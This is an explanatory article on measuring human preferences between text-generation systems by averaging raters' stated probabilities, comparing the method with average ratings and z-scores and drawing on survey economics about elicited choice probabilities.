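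One survey that Manski describes asked Americans aged 50 to 64 about Medicare Part B, optional insurance that covers doctors' services. Respondents gave the percent chance that they would buy it at age 66 if the premium stayed at about $45 a month, and then if it doubled to $90. None of them could be sure what their health or income would be by then. A percentage let them express that uncertainty, whereas a yes or no would have given only their best guess. *Using elicited choice probabilities to estimate random utility models* (Blass, Lach and Manski, 2010) later showed how to estimate people's preferences from such answers.

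If a rater who has read five poems from each system answers 70%, the number reflects both how much she likes those poems and how closely she expects the unread ones to resemble them. Two raters with identical tastes could read the same ten poems and answer 60% and 90%, because one of them expects the unread poems to differ more from those ten.

Economists call this sort of doubt resolvable uncertainty. Pedersen, Mørkbak and Scarpa (2020), in *Handling resolvable uncertainty from incomplete scenarios in future doctors' job choice*, define it as uncertainty that people expect to resolve by gathering more information before they choose. A rater can resolve doubt about unread outputs by reading them, but reading more outputs would not settle how much nonsense matters to Ben.

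Manski points out that a researcher who predicts behaviour from people's own forecasts doesn't need to know how they make their decisions. Likewise, an evaluator who asks Ana and Ben about the systems directly doesn't need to know how each of them judges a system. But Manski adds that such predictions are accurate only if people's forecasts are unbiased and their eventual choices are not strongly dependent on one another. Raters may well fail to meet the second condition, because they are all judging the same two systems. If X has a serious flaw that rarely shows up in five outputs, most raters will miss it, and their forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

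### How the average changes with exposure

A simple model shows how much the number of outputs can matter. Suppose a rater reads one output from each system for each of m prompts. For each prompt, let D be the amount by which she finds X's output better than Y's, and suppose D is normally distributed with mean δ and variance 1. She judges systems by their average output, so she would prefer X after full exposure if δ is greater than 0. For now, δ is the same for all raters.

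The rater doesn't know δ. Before she reads anything, her prior for it is standard normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, so she starts with a 50% chance of preferring X. We can then work out the average answer.

1. Let S be the sum of the m differences she observes. By Bayes' rule, her revised distribution for δ is normal with mean S/(m + 1) and variance 1/(m + 1).
2. Her answer is the probability that δ is positive, which is q = Φ(S/√(m + 1)). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.
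3. Different raters read different outputs, so S varies between them. It has mean mδ and variance m, which means that S/√(m + 1) has mean mδ/√(m + 1) and variance m/(m + 1).
4. If a normal variable has mean a and variance b², the average of its Φ values is Φ(a/√(1 + b²)). In this case 1 + b² = (2m + 1)/(m + 1), and the factors of √(m + 1) cancel.

The result is

average stated probability = Φ(mδ/√(2m + 1)).

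The output-level win rate is the probability that D is positive, Φ(δ). The table gives both quantities for two pairs of systems. X's advantage in the second pair is half as large as in the first.

| | δ = 1 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, m = 1 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Average answer, m = 2 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Average answer, m = 4 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Average answer, m = 8 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Output-level win rate | 0.84 | 0.69 |

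Within each column, the systems and the raters' tastes stay the same, and only the number of prompts raters see changes. The average answer rises because X's total advantage grows in proportion to m, while the random variation in the total grows only with √m. The win rate stays at 0.84 or 0.69 because it concerns a single pair of outputs. For any positive δ, the average answer is below the win rate when raters see one or two prompts and above it when they see three or more.

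Results from studies with different exposures are therefore not directly comparable. Suppose one study shows raters two outputs from each system and reports 0.81, while another shows them eight and reports 0.83. In the table, these figures correspond to an advantage of 1 in the first study and 0.5 in the second, so X's advantage is smaller in the study that reports the higher figure. Evaluators should always report m and compare estimates only when m is the same. The average then rises with δ, so the model puts pairs of systems in the right order.

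Low exposure also makes raters appear to disagree more than they do. When δ is 1 and each rater has seen one prompt, a tenth of them would answer below 0.42 and another tenth above 0.95. They all have the same taste and would all prefer X in the end, so the spread comes entirely from which outputs they read. An evaluator who measures disagreement by the variance of raters' answers should not attribute all of that variance to differences in taste.

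If raters start with an opinion, the choice of m can determine which system wins. Suppose they have heard that X is better, so their prior for δ has mean 1 instead of 0. The average answer is then Φ((1 + mδ)/√(2m + 1)). If Y is slightly better, with δ = −0.2, the average is 0.68 after one prompt, 0.53 after four and 0.44 after eight. In their story experiment, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky guarded against such prior opinions by identifying the writers only by letters.

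Real raters will not follow these numbers exactly, though in the 2022 image experiment answers did move away from 0.5 as raters saw more images, apart from the over-confident answers at m = 1. The normal distributions are also assumed for convenience, much as economists who analyse stated choice probabilities assume that resolvable uncertainty follows a Type I extreme value distribution. Méango (2026), in *Is the Distribution of Resolvable Uncertainty Type I Extreme Value?*, tested models with that assumption on data from four published studies and rejected them in all four. The models often still gave reasonable estimates of the median amount people would pay for something, but were less reliable about the full range of amounts. The table is likewise more reliable about the direction of the effect than about its size.

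### When calibrated raters remove the dependence

The raters in this model reason perfectly, so poor judgment does not cause the dependence on m. Good calibration may or may not remove this dependence, depending on what the evaluator averages over.

*Posterior Probabilities* (Hart and Rinott, 2022) begins from the well-known property that the probability a Bayesian gives to a claim, averaged over all the situations she thinks possible and weighted by her prior, stays the same however much evidence she sees. Suppose an evaluator tests many system pairs, and δ is distributed across them according to the raters' prior. The average answer over all the pairs is then 0.50 at every m, because the rise from 0.67 at m = 1 to 0.85 at m = 8 in the half where X is better cancels the fall from 0.33 to 0.15 in the other half.

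With one fixed pair, nothing cancels the change. Hart and Rinott show that when the truth is fixed, the average probability that a Bayesian gives to it never falls as evidence accumulates, and rises whenever the evidence is informative. The average probability of a particular false value can rise and fall many times, even when the evidence is just a series of coin tosses, so the answers for one pair may not always change as smoothly as they do in the table.

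Differences in taste make the effect weaker. Suppose δ varies from rater to rater, with mean 0.28 and variance 1, so that 61% of raters would prefer X after full exposure. If all raters start at 0.5, their average answer after m prompts is Φ(0.28m/(m + 1)). This is 0.56 after one prompt and 0.60 after eight, close to its limit of 0.61. If their prior matched the spread of tastes, they would start at 0.61 and the average would stay there at every m. But they could only have that prior if they knew in advance how the population divides over these two systems, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

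These cases also show why Manski's condition about dependence matters. When raters' eventual preferences are independent, the average of their calibrated forecasts should be close to the share who end up preferring X. But when δ is the same for everyone, all raters end up with the same preference. An average forecast of 0.72 then fairly summarizes what raters believe after one prompt, even though 100% of them will eventually prefer X.

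An evaluator can check for this by asking the same raters again as they read more. If they share a δ of 1, their average answer after two, four and eight prompts will be 0.81, 0.91 and 0.97. With the divided tastes above, it will be 0.57, 0.59 and 0.60. A small shared advantage is harder to recognise. With δ = 0.2, the averages would be 0.57, 0.61 and 0.65, and the evaluator would need many raters to distinguish them from those of a divided population.

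## Why probabilities can be averaged when ratings cannot

Averaging across raters makes sense only if a given number means the same thing for every rater. Ratings do not meet this condition, because the end points of each rater's utility scale are arbitrary. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that probabilities do meet it, and they are largely right, though not quite for the reason they give.

### Expected expected utility

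A rater's average score for a system estimates the system's expected utility to that rater. If we then average over raters, we get the system's expected expected utility (EEU):

EEU[X] = ∫ E[uᵢ(output of X)] p(uᵢ) duᵢ.

Here uᵢ is rater i's utility function, E is the average over X's outputs, and p(uᵢ) is how common that utility function is in the population. The formula for the population preference probability has the same form, with individual preference probabilities in place of expected utilities.

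Computer scientists use expected expected utility (EEU) when software has to make decisions for people whose tastes it has only partly recorded. Chajewska (2013) treats a person's utility for an outcome as a random variable in *Utilities as Random Variables*, and estimates its distribution from databases of other people's utilities, including a real one on prenatal diagnosis. The software can then choose the option with the highest EEU. But Boutilier (2003) warned in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* that such decisions depend on how we write down each utility function.

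An example with three raters shows the problem. Each rater scores outputs from X and Y on a scale from 0 to 100, and the table gives their average scores.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 20 | 80 |
| Raters 2 and 3 (each) | 55 | 50 |
| **Average of all three** | **43.3** | **60.0** |
| Raters 2 and 3 after stretching (each) | 75 | 25 |
| **Average of all three after stretching** | **56.7** | **43.3** |

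Y wins on the original scores. We get the stretched scores by multiplying every score from raters 2 and 3 by 10 and subtracting 475. This changes none of their preferences, yet X now wins. If these raters' scores for single outputs all lie between 47.5 and 57.5, the stretched scores also fall within the form's range, so they could have submitted either set.

Giving everyone the same form does not solve this, because one rater may score everything between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. If both raters score both systems, this difference in level does not affect the comparison, since a harsh rater lowers X's average and Y's by the same amount. But a rater who uses a wider range has more influence on the result. Rater 1 scores the systems 60 points apart and the other two raters score them only 5 points apart, so rater 1 outweighs the other two combined.

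### Why z-scores are only a partial repair

A common remedy is to convert scores to z-scores. The evaluator subtracts a rater's mean score from each of that rater's scores and divides the result by the rater's standard deviation. Every rater's scores then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. WMT, the annual machine translation competition, based its official rankings on z-scores in the years that *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) examined.

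Z-scores work well when raters score the same outputs and differ only in how harsh they are or how much of the scale they use. At WMT, different raters mostly scored different translations. A rater with a low mean may be harsh or may have received bad translations, and z-scores remove the difference in either case. In an example from Knowles, a score of 50 has a z-score of 0 when the rater's four scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75. It rises to 0.39 if the scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, and falls to −0.39 if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100. A translation therefore gets a higher z-score if the rater also happens to see a terrible one.

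To find out whether this affected real rankings, Knowles removed the human translations from the data and recalculated the machines' z-scores. If z-scores corrected only for differences between raters, the machines would have stayed in the same order. The order changed in 4 of the 21 rankings in which raters judged sentences in isolation, and in 18 of the 25 in which they judged sentences within a document. In the document rankings, most raters saw only some of the systems. Many of the changes merely swapped systems with very similar scores.

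Suppose instead that all raters score the same outputs. Z-scores only shift and rescale the scores, so they work for a distribution of any shape, despite Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's objection that scores may not be normally distributed. The more serious difficulty is that raters 2 and 3 may use a narrow range of scores either because they habitually stay near the middle of the scale despite strong preferences, or because they hardly care which system they get. If each rater gave all of a system's outputs the same score, z-scores would put the systems equally far apart for all three raters, and X would win by two to one. That would be reasonable if raters 2 and 3 had strong preferences, but it would exaggerate their preferences if they hardly cared.

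There is still an argument for z-scores as a voting rule. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes a result by the philosophers MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord about people who vote by submitting their utility functions. If we know very little about those functions in advance, giving them all the same variance makes each person equally likely to change the outcome. An evaluator who wants raters to have equal influence could therefore use z-scores, but the scores would not measure how much each rater likes a system.

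### Extremum equivalence

Two things about a utility function are arbitrary: where zero lies and how big one unit is. Fixing the values of two outcomes settles both. Boutilier's condition, extremum equivalence, fixes the best and the worst. It has two parts:

1. All raters agree on which outcome is best and which is worst.
2. All raters give the best outcome the same utility, and all give the worst outcome the same lower utility, which must not be negative.

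Boutilier proved that this condition and the continuity axiom are together enough to make EEU usable. Continuity guarantees that every output is exactly as good to the rater as some gamble on the two extremes. Two raters who both say 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 are then referring to the same gamble, a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. Some evaluators ask for scores relative to a single reference text, which fixes only one point on the scale, so raters can still use units of different sizes.

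The second part of the condition is easy to meet mathematically, because we can always rescale a person's utilities so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1 (*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)*, 2015). But by doing this for everyone, we decide that moving from worst to best is worth the same to each person. A refugee whose asylum claim depends on a translation has more at stake than a tourist reading a menu. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) reports a broad consensus in economics that comparing utilities between people requires value judgments from outside the data. The paper's own theory calls utilities comparable when they share a unit of measurement, but often several units are possible, and different units generally lead to different rankings of the options.

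### Translations and stories

The first part of the condition is plausible for translation. A sentence about train times has few good translations, so an evaluator could show raters a correct one to mark the top of the scale and a garbled one to mark the bottom. WMT had both kinds of text. In its older format, raters compared each machine translation with a human one and also scored "bad references", which the organisers made by replacing random parts of human translations. The organisers used these to check raters' work, but they could also have marked the bottom of the scale.

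Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite WMT as a competition that follows much of their advice on ratings. The format WMT used in 2019 for translations out of English follows it less closely. Raters saw the original sentence instead of a human translation, and they scored the human translation as if it came from another competing system. A rater could therefore score the human translation below a machine translation, and it then no longer marked the top of the scale.

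Raters are unlikely to agree on the end points of a scale for stories and poems. One rater's ideal birthday poem may be a solemn sonnet and another's a series of jokes, and each may put the other's favourite near the bottom, so no reference text could mark the top of the scale for both.

An evaluator could instead set each rater's scale to run from that rater's worst option to their best. Economists call adding up utilities on these scales relative utilitarianism. In *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, Aziz (2019) lists several reasons for using such scales, including that they give each person an equal say and stop people from gaining influence by reporting enormous utilities.

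Relative utilitarianism has a weakness that Kenneth Arrow noticed in 1951. As *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) explains, the result can change when someone adds or removes an option that is worse than another for everybody. If X and Y are the only options in the three-rater example, rater 1 gives 0 to X and 1 to Y, the others do the reverse, and X wins with an average of 0.67 against 0.33. Adding a system Z that all three put last, with an original score of 10 from rater 1 and 0 from the others, changes the scales. Rater 1 now gives X 0.14 and Y 1, while the others give X 1 and Y 0.91, so Y wins with an average of 0.94 against 0.71.

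### How a five-point scale can reverse one rater's preference

Average ratings can also misrepresent a single rater's preferences, even if she obeys all four axioms. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show this for Likert scales in a favourable case, where the rater regards the five points as equally spaced. She places her utilities on a scale from 0 to 5 and rounds each one up to a whole number. Suppose she values every output of X at 3.0, half of Y's outputs at 1.1 and the other half at 4.1.

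| | Utility of outputs | Mean utility | Ratings | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Always 3.0 | 3.0 | Always 3 | 3.0 |
| Y | 1.1 or 4.1 | 2.6 | 2 or 5 | 3.5 |

She prefers X but gives Y the higher average rating. Rounding adds 0.9 to each of Y's outputs and nothing to X's, which more than makes up for Y's deficit of 0.4. Average ratings reverse a preference whenever the worse system's average gain from rounding exceeds the better system's by more than the difference in their mean utilities. Since rounding up adds less than 1 to any output, a reversal is impossible if the mean utilities are at least 1 apart.

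Rounding to the nearest whole number does not prevent reversals either. If all of X's outputs had a utility of 3.4 and Y's were split equally between 2.6 and 3.6, X would have the higher mean utility (3.4 against 3.1) but the lower mean rating (3.0 against 3.5).

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that new systems are often only slightly better than old ones, so small gaps are common. But a reversal also requires rounding to favour one system, and this may happen less often than the example suggests. Every output in the table lies on or just above a boundary between ratings. Suppose instead that the utilities of each system's outputs follow a bell curve, well away from the ends of the scale. If the standard deviation is 0.3 for both systems, rounding can favour one of them by at most about 0.11 points. If it is 0.5, the maximum falls to less than 0.005 points. Reversals are therefore a danger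 mainly when a system's outputs are nearly uniform in quality or fall into a few distinct groups.

Uneven spacing between the points is harder to dismiss. For a rater who cares more about avoiding bad outputs than about getting excellent ones, ratings of 1 to 5 might stand for utilities of 0, 40, 60, 70 and 75. A system that always earns a 3 would then have a mean utility of 60, while one that earns 2s and 5s equally often would have a higher average rating, 3.5, but a lower mean utility, 57.5. Z-scores cannot correct this, because they keep the five points equally spaced. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales treated the points as equally spaced, and only one gave a reason.

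They recommend a continuous scale, which removes most of the rounding but does not guarantee even spacing. A rater may still feel that the step from 10 to 20 is larger than the step from 80 to 90.

### Why probabilities are easier to compare

Their shared range of 0 to 1 cannot fully explain why individual preference probabilities are comparable, though Ethayarajh and Jurafsky call them "inherently comparable" for that reason. We could divide ratings from 0 to 100 by 100 to give them the same range, but stretching two raters' scores would still change which system wins.

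Probabilities have fixed meanings, which helps when we average them. A rater who answers 0 is certain that she prefers Y, one who answers 1 is certain that she prefers X, and one who answers 0.5 considers the two equally likely. The values in between also have a meaning, because they are forecasts that can prove accurate or inaccurate. If we changed a rater's answer from 0.6 to 0.9, we would be attributing a different belief to her, whereas we attributed no new belief to raters 2 and 3 when we changed their ratings from 55 to 75.

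Economists have made a similar argument for asking about probabilities in surveys. Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, contrasts probability questions with verbal ones, such as the American General Social Survey question that asks whether people think losing their job is "very likely", "fairly likely", "not too likely" or "not at all likely". Studies have found that people interpret such phrases quite differently. Manski argues that different people's probability answers may be comparable because probability provides "a well-defined absolute numerical scale".

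We can also write the population preference probability as an expected expected utility. For each rater, give a value of 1 to the system that she would prefer if she knew both well, and 0 to the other. If she puts her chance of preferring X at q, then X's expected value to her is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q,

and Y's is 1 − q. Averaging over raters gives X an EEU of P[X ≻ Y] and Y an EEU of 1 − P[X ≻ Y]. X therefore has the higher EEU whenever the population preference probability is above 0.5.

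On this scale, every rater gives a value of 1 to getting the system she prefers and 0 to getting the other one. This is true even when raters prefer different systems. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's method therefore satisfies the assumption of extremum equivalence by redefining the outcomes, although they write that it does away with the assumption. Aziz mentions a related way to justify a common scale, which is to interpret a person's utility for an outcome as their certainty of liking it.

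If the three raters in the first example are certain of their preferences, the population preference probability is two thirds in favour of X both before and after the stretch. Relative utilitarianism gave the same result when X and Y were the only options. Unlike that result, the probability need not change when Z is added, because the raters are still comparing only X and Y.

### The loss of intensity

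The disadvantage of this scale is that it counts slight and strong preferences equally. Suppose the original scores were comparable. Choosing X over Y would then lose sixty points for rater 1 and gain only five for each of the other two, so there would be a good case for Y. The population preference probability for X would still be two thirds. It would also be two thirds if raters 2 and 3 had the strong preferences and rater 1 had the slight one.

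If most customers find X's letters slightly more pleasant but a minority find them unusable, a company that relies on this number may choose X and lose the minority without winning anyone new. Average ratings would reveal this only if the raters used the form in the same way, and the company couldn't know whether they had. We lose information about the size of preferences only when we compare people. A single rater's scores on a continuous scale can still show how large her own preference is, because extremum equivalence matters only when we combine several raters.

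To measure intensity across raters, an evaluator needs a unit they all share. In the simplest example from Caradonna and Raines, the unit is a quantity of some good, and each person's utility rises by one for every extra unit of it. For a writing service, the good might be time saved on editing. Rater 1 might say that X's letters would be as good as Y's if X's took 30 minutes less to edit, while raters 2 and 3 might each put Y only one minute behind X. These answers are in the same unit, but a minute may matter more to a busy lawyer than to a retiree. Money raises the same difficulty, and Caradonna and Raines note that economists have limited justification for treating monetary measures of wellbeing as comparable between people.

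### When equal evidence produces 60 and 95

Part of the scale problem comes back if raters use the probability scale differently. Suppose two raters have read the same outputs and are equally sure that they prefer X, but one writes 60% and the other writes 95%. The second answer is 4.5 times as far from 50%, so it shifts the average away from 50% by 4.5 times as much.

Differences in how raters use the probability scale can change which system wins. For example, suppose three raters are equally sure of their preferences, two for X and one for Y. If all three give cautious probabilities of preferring X, such as 60%, 60% and 40%, the average is 53% and X wins. If the rater who prefers Y gives 5% instead, the average falls to 42% and Y wins. As in the first example, one rater has outweighed two others by using more of the scale.

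Probabilities limit this effect in ways that utilities do not. Since 50% means the same to everyone, a rater who leans towards X always pulls the average towards X. No answer can be more than 50 points from 50%. People also round their answers, typically to multiples of 5 or 10 according to Manski, and *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* cites strong evidence that some round more than others. Rounding to the nearest 10 moves an answer by at most 5 points, but using only 0, 50 and 100 can move it by as much as 25.

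Answers of 60% and 95% can also reflect a real difference in what raters expect from the outputs they haven't read. An evaluator can check this by having many such raters read much more and recording which system they end up preferring. If 60% of those who said 60% and 95% of those who said 95% come to prefer X, the probabilities were accurate. If the proportion is the same in both groups, the raters differed only in how they used the numbers, and the evaluator can correct for that. Further reading could not show whether 55 and 50 or 75 and 25 were the right scores for raters 2 and 3, because both pairs describe the same preferences.

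## Asking raters for a probability

The accuracy of raters' probabilities depends partly on how an evaluator asks for them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky call their protocol system-level probabilistic assessment (SPA). The evaluator draws m prompts at random from the mix relevant to the task and gives each rater one output from X and one from Y for every prompt. The evaluator could use different prompts for the two systems, but raters would then find the systems harder to compare and be less sure of their answers. Each rater takes part only once, because someone who had read two batches would have seen more outputs than the other raters.

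After reading, the rater gives a number from 0 to 100 for the "% chance that system X is a better writer than system Y". In the 2022 story experiment, the instructions told raters to put 100 if they were totally certain that writer A was better than writer E, 0 if they were totally certain that A was "no better than" E, 50 if they had no idea, and a number in between if they were only somewhat certain. They also said that five stories from each writer were too few for total certainty, but that raters would usually have some idea. This probably discouraged answers of 0, 50 and 100.

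The words "no better than" cause a small problem. A rater who is certain that two writers are equally good is also certain that A is no better than E, and so should answer 0 under the instructions, but the formula requires an answer of 50. Most raters probably took the phrase to mean "worse than", which would have been clearer.

### "Better writer" and preferred writer

The formula averages each rater's chance of preferring X, but the question is about which system writes better. A rater might think X's solemn stories are better written and still prefer to read Y's. The instructions also defined a good story as coherent, fluent, interesting and relevant to the prompt, so a careful rater would have judged by those criteria even if she mainly wanted funny stories.

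Some raters may treat which system is better as a question of fact. If their answers average 70%, that is their average confidence that X is better, not the share of them who would choose X.

Others may answer according to what they expect most people to think. The story experiment gave them a reason to do so, because the experimenters warned in the instructions that they would reject work if the answers were "unusually different from other survey respondents". Suppose 60% of raters are sure that they prefer X and 40% are sure that they prefer Y, so the population preference probability is 60%. If every rater instead gives a 90% chance that most people prefer X, the average is 90%, which doesn't reflect the 40% who prefer Y.

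An evaluator could avoid these readings by asking, "If you had read many more stories by both writers, what is the percent chance that you would prefer X's?" Each answer would be one of the forecasts that the average is meant to combine. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky similarly advise evaluators who ask about coherence, grammar and accuracy separately to also ask raters directly whether they prefer X to Y, because there is no simple way to combine the separate probabilities.

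### The two assumptions

SPA assumes first that raters' stated preferences are unbiased, which means that

stated probability = true probability + error,

where the error is zero on average. A rater whose true probability is 70% may write 60% or 80%, as long as she is no more likely to err in one direction than the other by the same amount. The second assumption is complementarity, which the formula already used: a rater's probabilities of preferring X and of preferring Y add up to 100%.

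The first assumption cannot hold exactly for raters who are certain. If a rater's true probability is 100%, any error must be downwards, so her average error is below zero unless she never makes one. The survey in *Touching beliefs* included test questions with known answers. On one about a holiday at Diwali, the right answer was 100%, but about 5% of respondents gave an inconsistent answer and the average was 98%. Errors did not average to zero in the middle of the scale either. When the true chance of picking a particular ball was 40%, the average answer was 34.5%.

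Mistakes by raters who should answer 0% or 100% pull the average towards 50%. For example, if 80% of raters are certain that they prefer X, the rest are certain that they prefer Y, and one in ten of each group writes 50% by mistake, the average falls from 80% to 77%. This matters more at high exposure, when more raters are certain.

### Asking the question both ways

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest an optional check to identify raters who do not understand probability. The evaluator asks for the chance that X is better than Y and, separately, for the chance that Y is better than X. The two answers should add up to 100%, but to allow for some error, the evaluator drops only raters whose answers add up to more than 110%. A rater who compares several pairs of systems must pass the check for every pair.

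The check removes a rater who writes 80% both times but keeps one who writes 20% both times, although both are equally inconsistent. It also keeps raters who write 50% every time without reading anything.

Because the check removes only high totals, it biases the remaining answers downward. Suppose some raters choose each answer at random, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely. About 60% of them would pass, and those who passed would give an average answer of 36% to each question. An evaluator who averaged only their answers about X being better would conclude that they preferred Y, while one who averaged only their answers about Y being better would conclude that they preferred X.

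Careful raters can fail the check too. If their two answers have independent, normally distributed errors, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 24% of them will fail. Those who pass will have erred downwards more often than upwards, so their average answer to either question will be about 3 points too low.

One remedy is to drop raters whose answers add up to less than 90% as well. Another is to use both answers:

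combined answer = (chance that X is better + 100 − chance that Y is better) / 2.

A rater who writes 80% for X and 30% for Y has a combined answer of 75%. In both examples above, the combined answers are unbiased even if the evaluator drops only the high totals. Combining also cancels any general tendency to write numbers that are too low or too high.

In their image experiment, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found that the two forms of the question gave matching results after the check removed some raters. This is weak evidence for complementarity, because the check selects raters whose answers come closer to summing to 1.

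### What economists learned from the same technique

Economists began asking people for the probabilities of their own choices more than half a century before SPA. Surveys in the United States had long asked households whether they intended to buy a car, but households that had said no bought most of the cars. Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, suspected that households answering "no" could differ widely in their chances of buying.

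To test this, the US Census Bureau went back in July 1964 to some 800 households that had just answered questions about their intentions. This time, interviewers asked about the "prospects" that someone in the family would buy a car within 6, 12 or 24 months. People chose one of eleven points, ranging from "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)" to "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)". The interviewers returned six months later to find out which households had bought a car.

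The probabilities separated households that the first survey had grouped together. Of 300 that had reported no plans to buy a car, 180 put their chance at zero for all three periods, and 8 of these (4%) bought one. Of the other 120 households, 24 (20%) bought one. Juster found that the probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car purchases as stated intentions did. Everyone who had answered "don't know" about their intentions, a tenth of the sample, gave a probability.

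Blass and colleagues used percentages to study how much Israeli households valued a reliable electricity supply. In the summer of 2005, interviewers visited 557 households and presented each with ten choices between two service plans. The plans differed in the number of power cuts, their length and the bill. For example, one choice was between a plan with five short cuts in a season and a bill of 360 shekels and a plan with no cuts and a bill of 480 shekels. Respondents gave the percent chance they would choose each plan, and the interviewers told them the two numbers should add up to 100.

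Respondents answered 97.5% of the questions, and 84% of their answers showed some doubt, falling strictly between 0 and 100. The two numbers always added up to 100, as complementarity requires, but this shows only that people could follow the instructions, which required it. Some estimates of how much people minded power cuts differed moderately between earlier and later questions, although the estimates for cost did not, so asking many questions in a row may have affected the answers. An evaluator who asks each rater about several pairs of systems should therefore vary the order.

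Pedersen and colleagues compared asking for probabilities with asking for plain choices. In 2015 they surveyed 316 Danish medical students in their final years of study about jobs in rural general practice. Each student saw twelve pairs of jobs, which differed in pay, control over working hours, distance from family and four other features. Students born on even dates gave probabilities on a slider, and those born on odd dates chose a job or said they were indifferent.

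| | Probabilities | Plain choices |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 149 | 167 |
| Answers of exactly 50%, or "indifferent" | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| Answers of 0% or 100% | 15.1% | Not applicable |
| Correct predictions within the same group | 75% | 78% |
| Correct predictions for students left out of the model | 75% | 79% |

The last two rows come from statistical models that predicted which job a student would favour. The probabilities did slightly worse, but this test ignores most of what they add, because it counted a prediction as correct whenever the model and the student were on the same side of 50%. It therefore treated an answer of 55% the same as one of 95%.

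Kettlewell, Walker and Yoo (2024), in *Alternative Models of Preference Heterogeneity for Elicited Choice Probabilities*, also randomly assigned people to make choices or state probabilities, in a study of alternative-fuel cars in Australia. The results were broadly similar, and many of the differences favoured probabilities. For example, only the probability data showed that people disliked cars that run on liquid petroleum gas, a dislike that fits what has since happened in the market.

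Juster's study is the most useful of these for judging accuracy, because it compared the probabilities people gave with what they later did. The others show that people will readily give probabilities for hypothetical choices, and that the results resemble those from asking them simply to choose. None of the studies involved inferring a system's quality from a handful of its outputs.

Researchers who want to know how much people value each feature of a job or a car need further assumptions to convert probabilities into utilities. Méango rejected the standard model of people's uncertainty in four studies, which covered 247 students in New York, 587 students in Ivory Coast, 1,861 US residents and 1,150 students in Arizona. The problem could be the assumed distribution, the model of utility, or the assumption that people held everything unmentioned constant. The Ivorian data point most clearly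 to the distribution. An evaluator who only averages raters' answers needs none of these assumptions.

Méango's notes on the raw answers are more relevant to SPA. The New York students rounded to multiples of 5 or 10 but did not use 0, 50 or 100 unusually often. The Arizona students estimated their chance of returning to university under different conditions during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 58% of them answered 0 at least once. The US residents, who were asked about moving house, also gave many answers of 0 or 100. So how often people use the ends of the scale seems to depend on the question as well as the person.

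### When 50% means "don't know"

In surveys that let people write any number from 0 to 100, 50 is often suspiciously common. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, attribute this to people using the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty" to say they are unsure, without having a probability in mind.

Later work supports this explanation. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then asked whether each answer was a good estimate or meant they did not know. People were more likely to say they did not know after answering 50% than after other answers. Those with less education or weaker number skills were more likely to answer 50%. The probabilities that people said meant they did not know were also less closely related to age and illnesses,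 so they contained less information.

Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, identified uninformative answers by looking for contradictions. Americans in a survey from 1999 to 2001 gave the lowest and highest values that a $1,000 investment might reach in a year, and then the chance that it would exceed various amounts. A person who gives $600 as the lowest value but sees only a 50% chance of more than $500 has probably not thought about the second answer. At least 65% of the answers of 50% were uninformative by this test. But 50s made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers, and most of the others were also round numbers. Raters who have just read ten stories know more about them than most people know about next year's share prices, so a smaller proportion of 50s is probably uninformative in SPA.

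In SPA, 50% is the correct answer for a rater who has no idea which system she prefers. It is wrong if she has a slight preference but cannot put a number on it. An evaluator could follow up every 50% by asking which system the rater would pick if she had to choose. Some surveys instead ask whether 50% meant "equally likely" or "unsure", and researchers then exclude the people who were unsure. In SPA, excluding them would remove raters who followed the instructions.

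The design of the answer form also affects how often people choose 50%. In a pilot survey of 192 households near Detroit, Juster used a scale that labeled the middle point "about even chance (50-50)" and described the points around it only in words, such as "slightly better than even chance". Far more people chose the middle than the points next to it. For the 1964 survey he gave odds for every point, and the peak disappeared. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, randomly assigned people in a Dutch survey to write a number or to mark a line from 0% to 100%. The line reduced answers of 0%, 50% and 100%, especially among people with weak number skills.

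### Overconfidence, underconfidence and the average

Juster's respondents underestimated their chance of buying a car. Their average stated chance for the next six months was 12%, but 17% bought one, even though strikes had made new cars scarce. In the Detroit pilot, the figures were 17% and 22%. If raters similarly underestimate the chance of whatever the question names, SPA will understate the preference for X when they give the chance that X is better, and overstate it when they give the chance that Y is better.

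Some respondents were also too certain. Among households that had no plans to buy a car and said their chance of buying one within six months was zero, 8% bought one in that time. Juster recognised that random mistakes could explain part of this, because anyone who wrongly answers zero must have a true chance above zero. If some raters who answered 0% later prefer X, overconfidence may therefore not be the only cause.

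People who give extreme answers do not always feel certain. When Pedersen and colleagues asked the students how sure they were of their answers, 69% of those who had used only 0% and 100% said they were uncertain, compared with 57% of those who had used other numbers. Some of those who gave only extreme answers may have used the slider to vote for one job or the other.

We can see how such errors affect the average in the mixed population from earlier, where half of the raters have a true probability of 90%, three in ten have 40% and two in ten have 20%.

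| What raters do | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Give their true probabilities | 61.0% |
| One in five in each group writes 50% | 58.8% |
| Everyone whose true probability is 20% writes 50% | 67.0% |
| Everyone rounds to 0%, 50% or 100% | 65.0% |
| Everyone answers 5 points too low | 56.0% |
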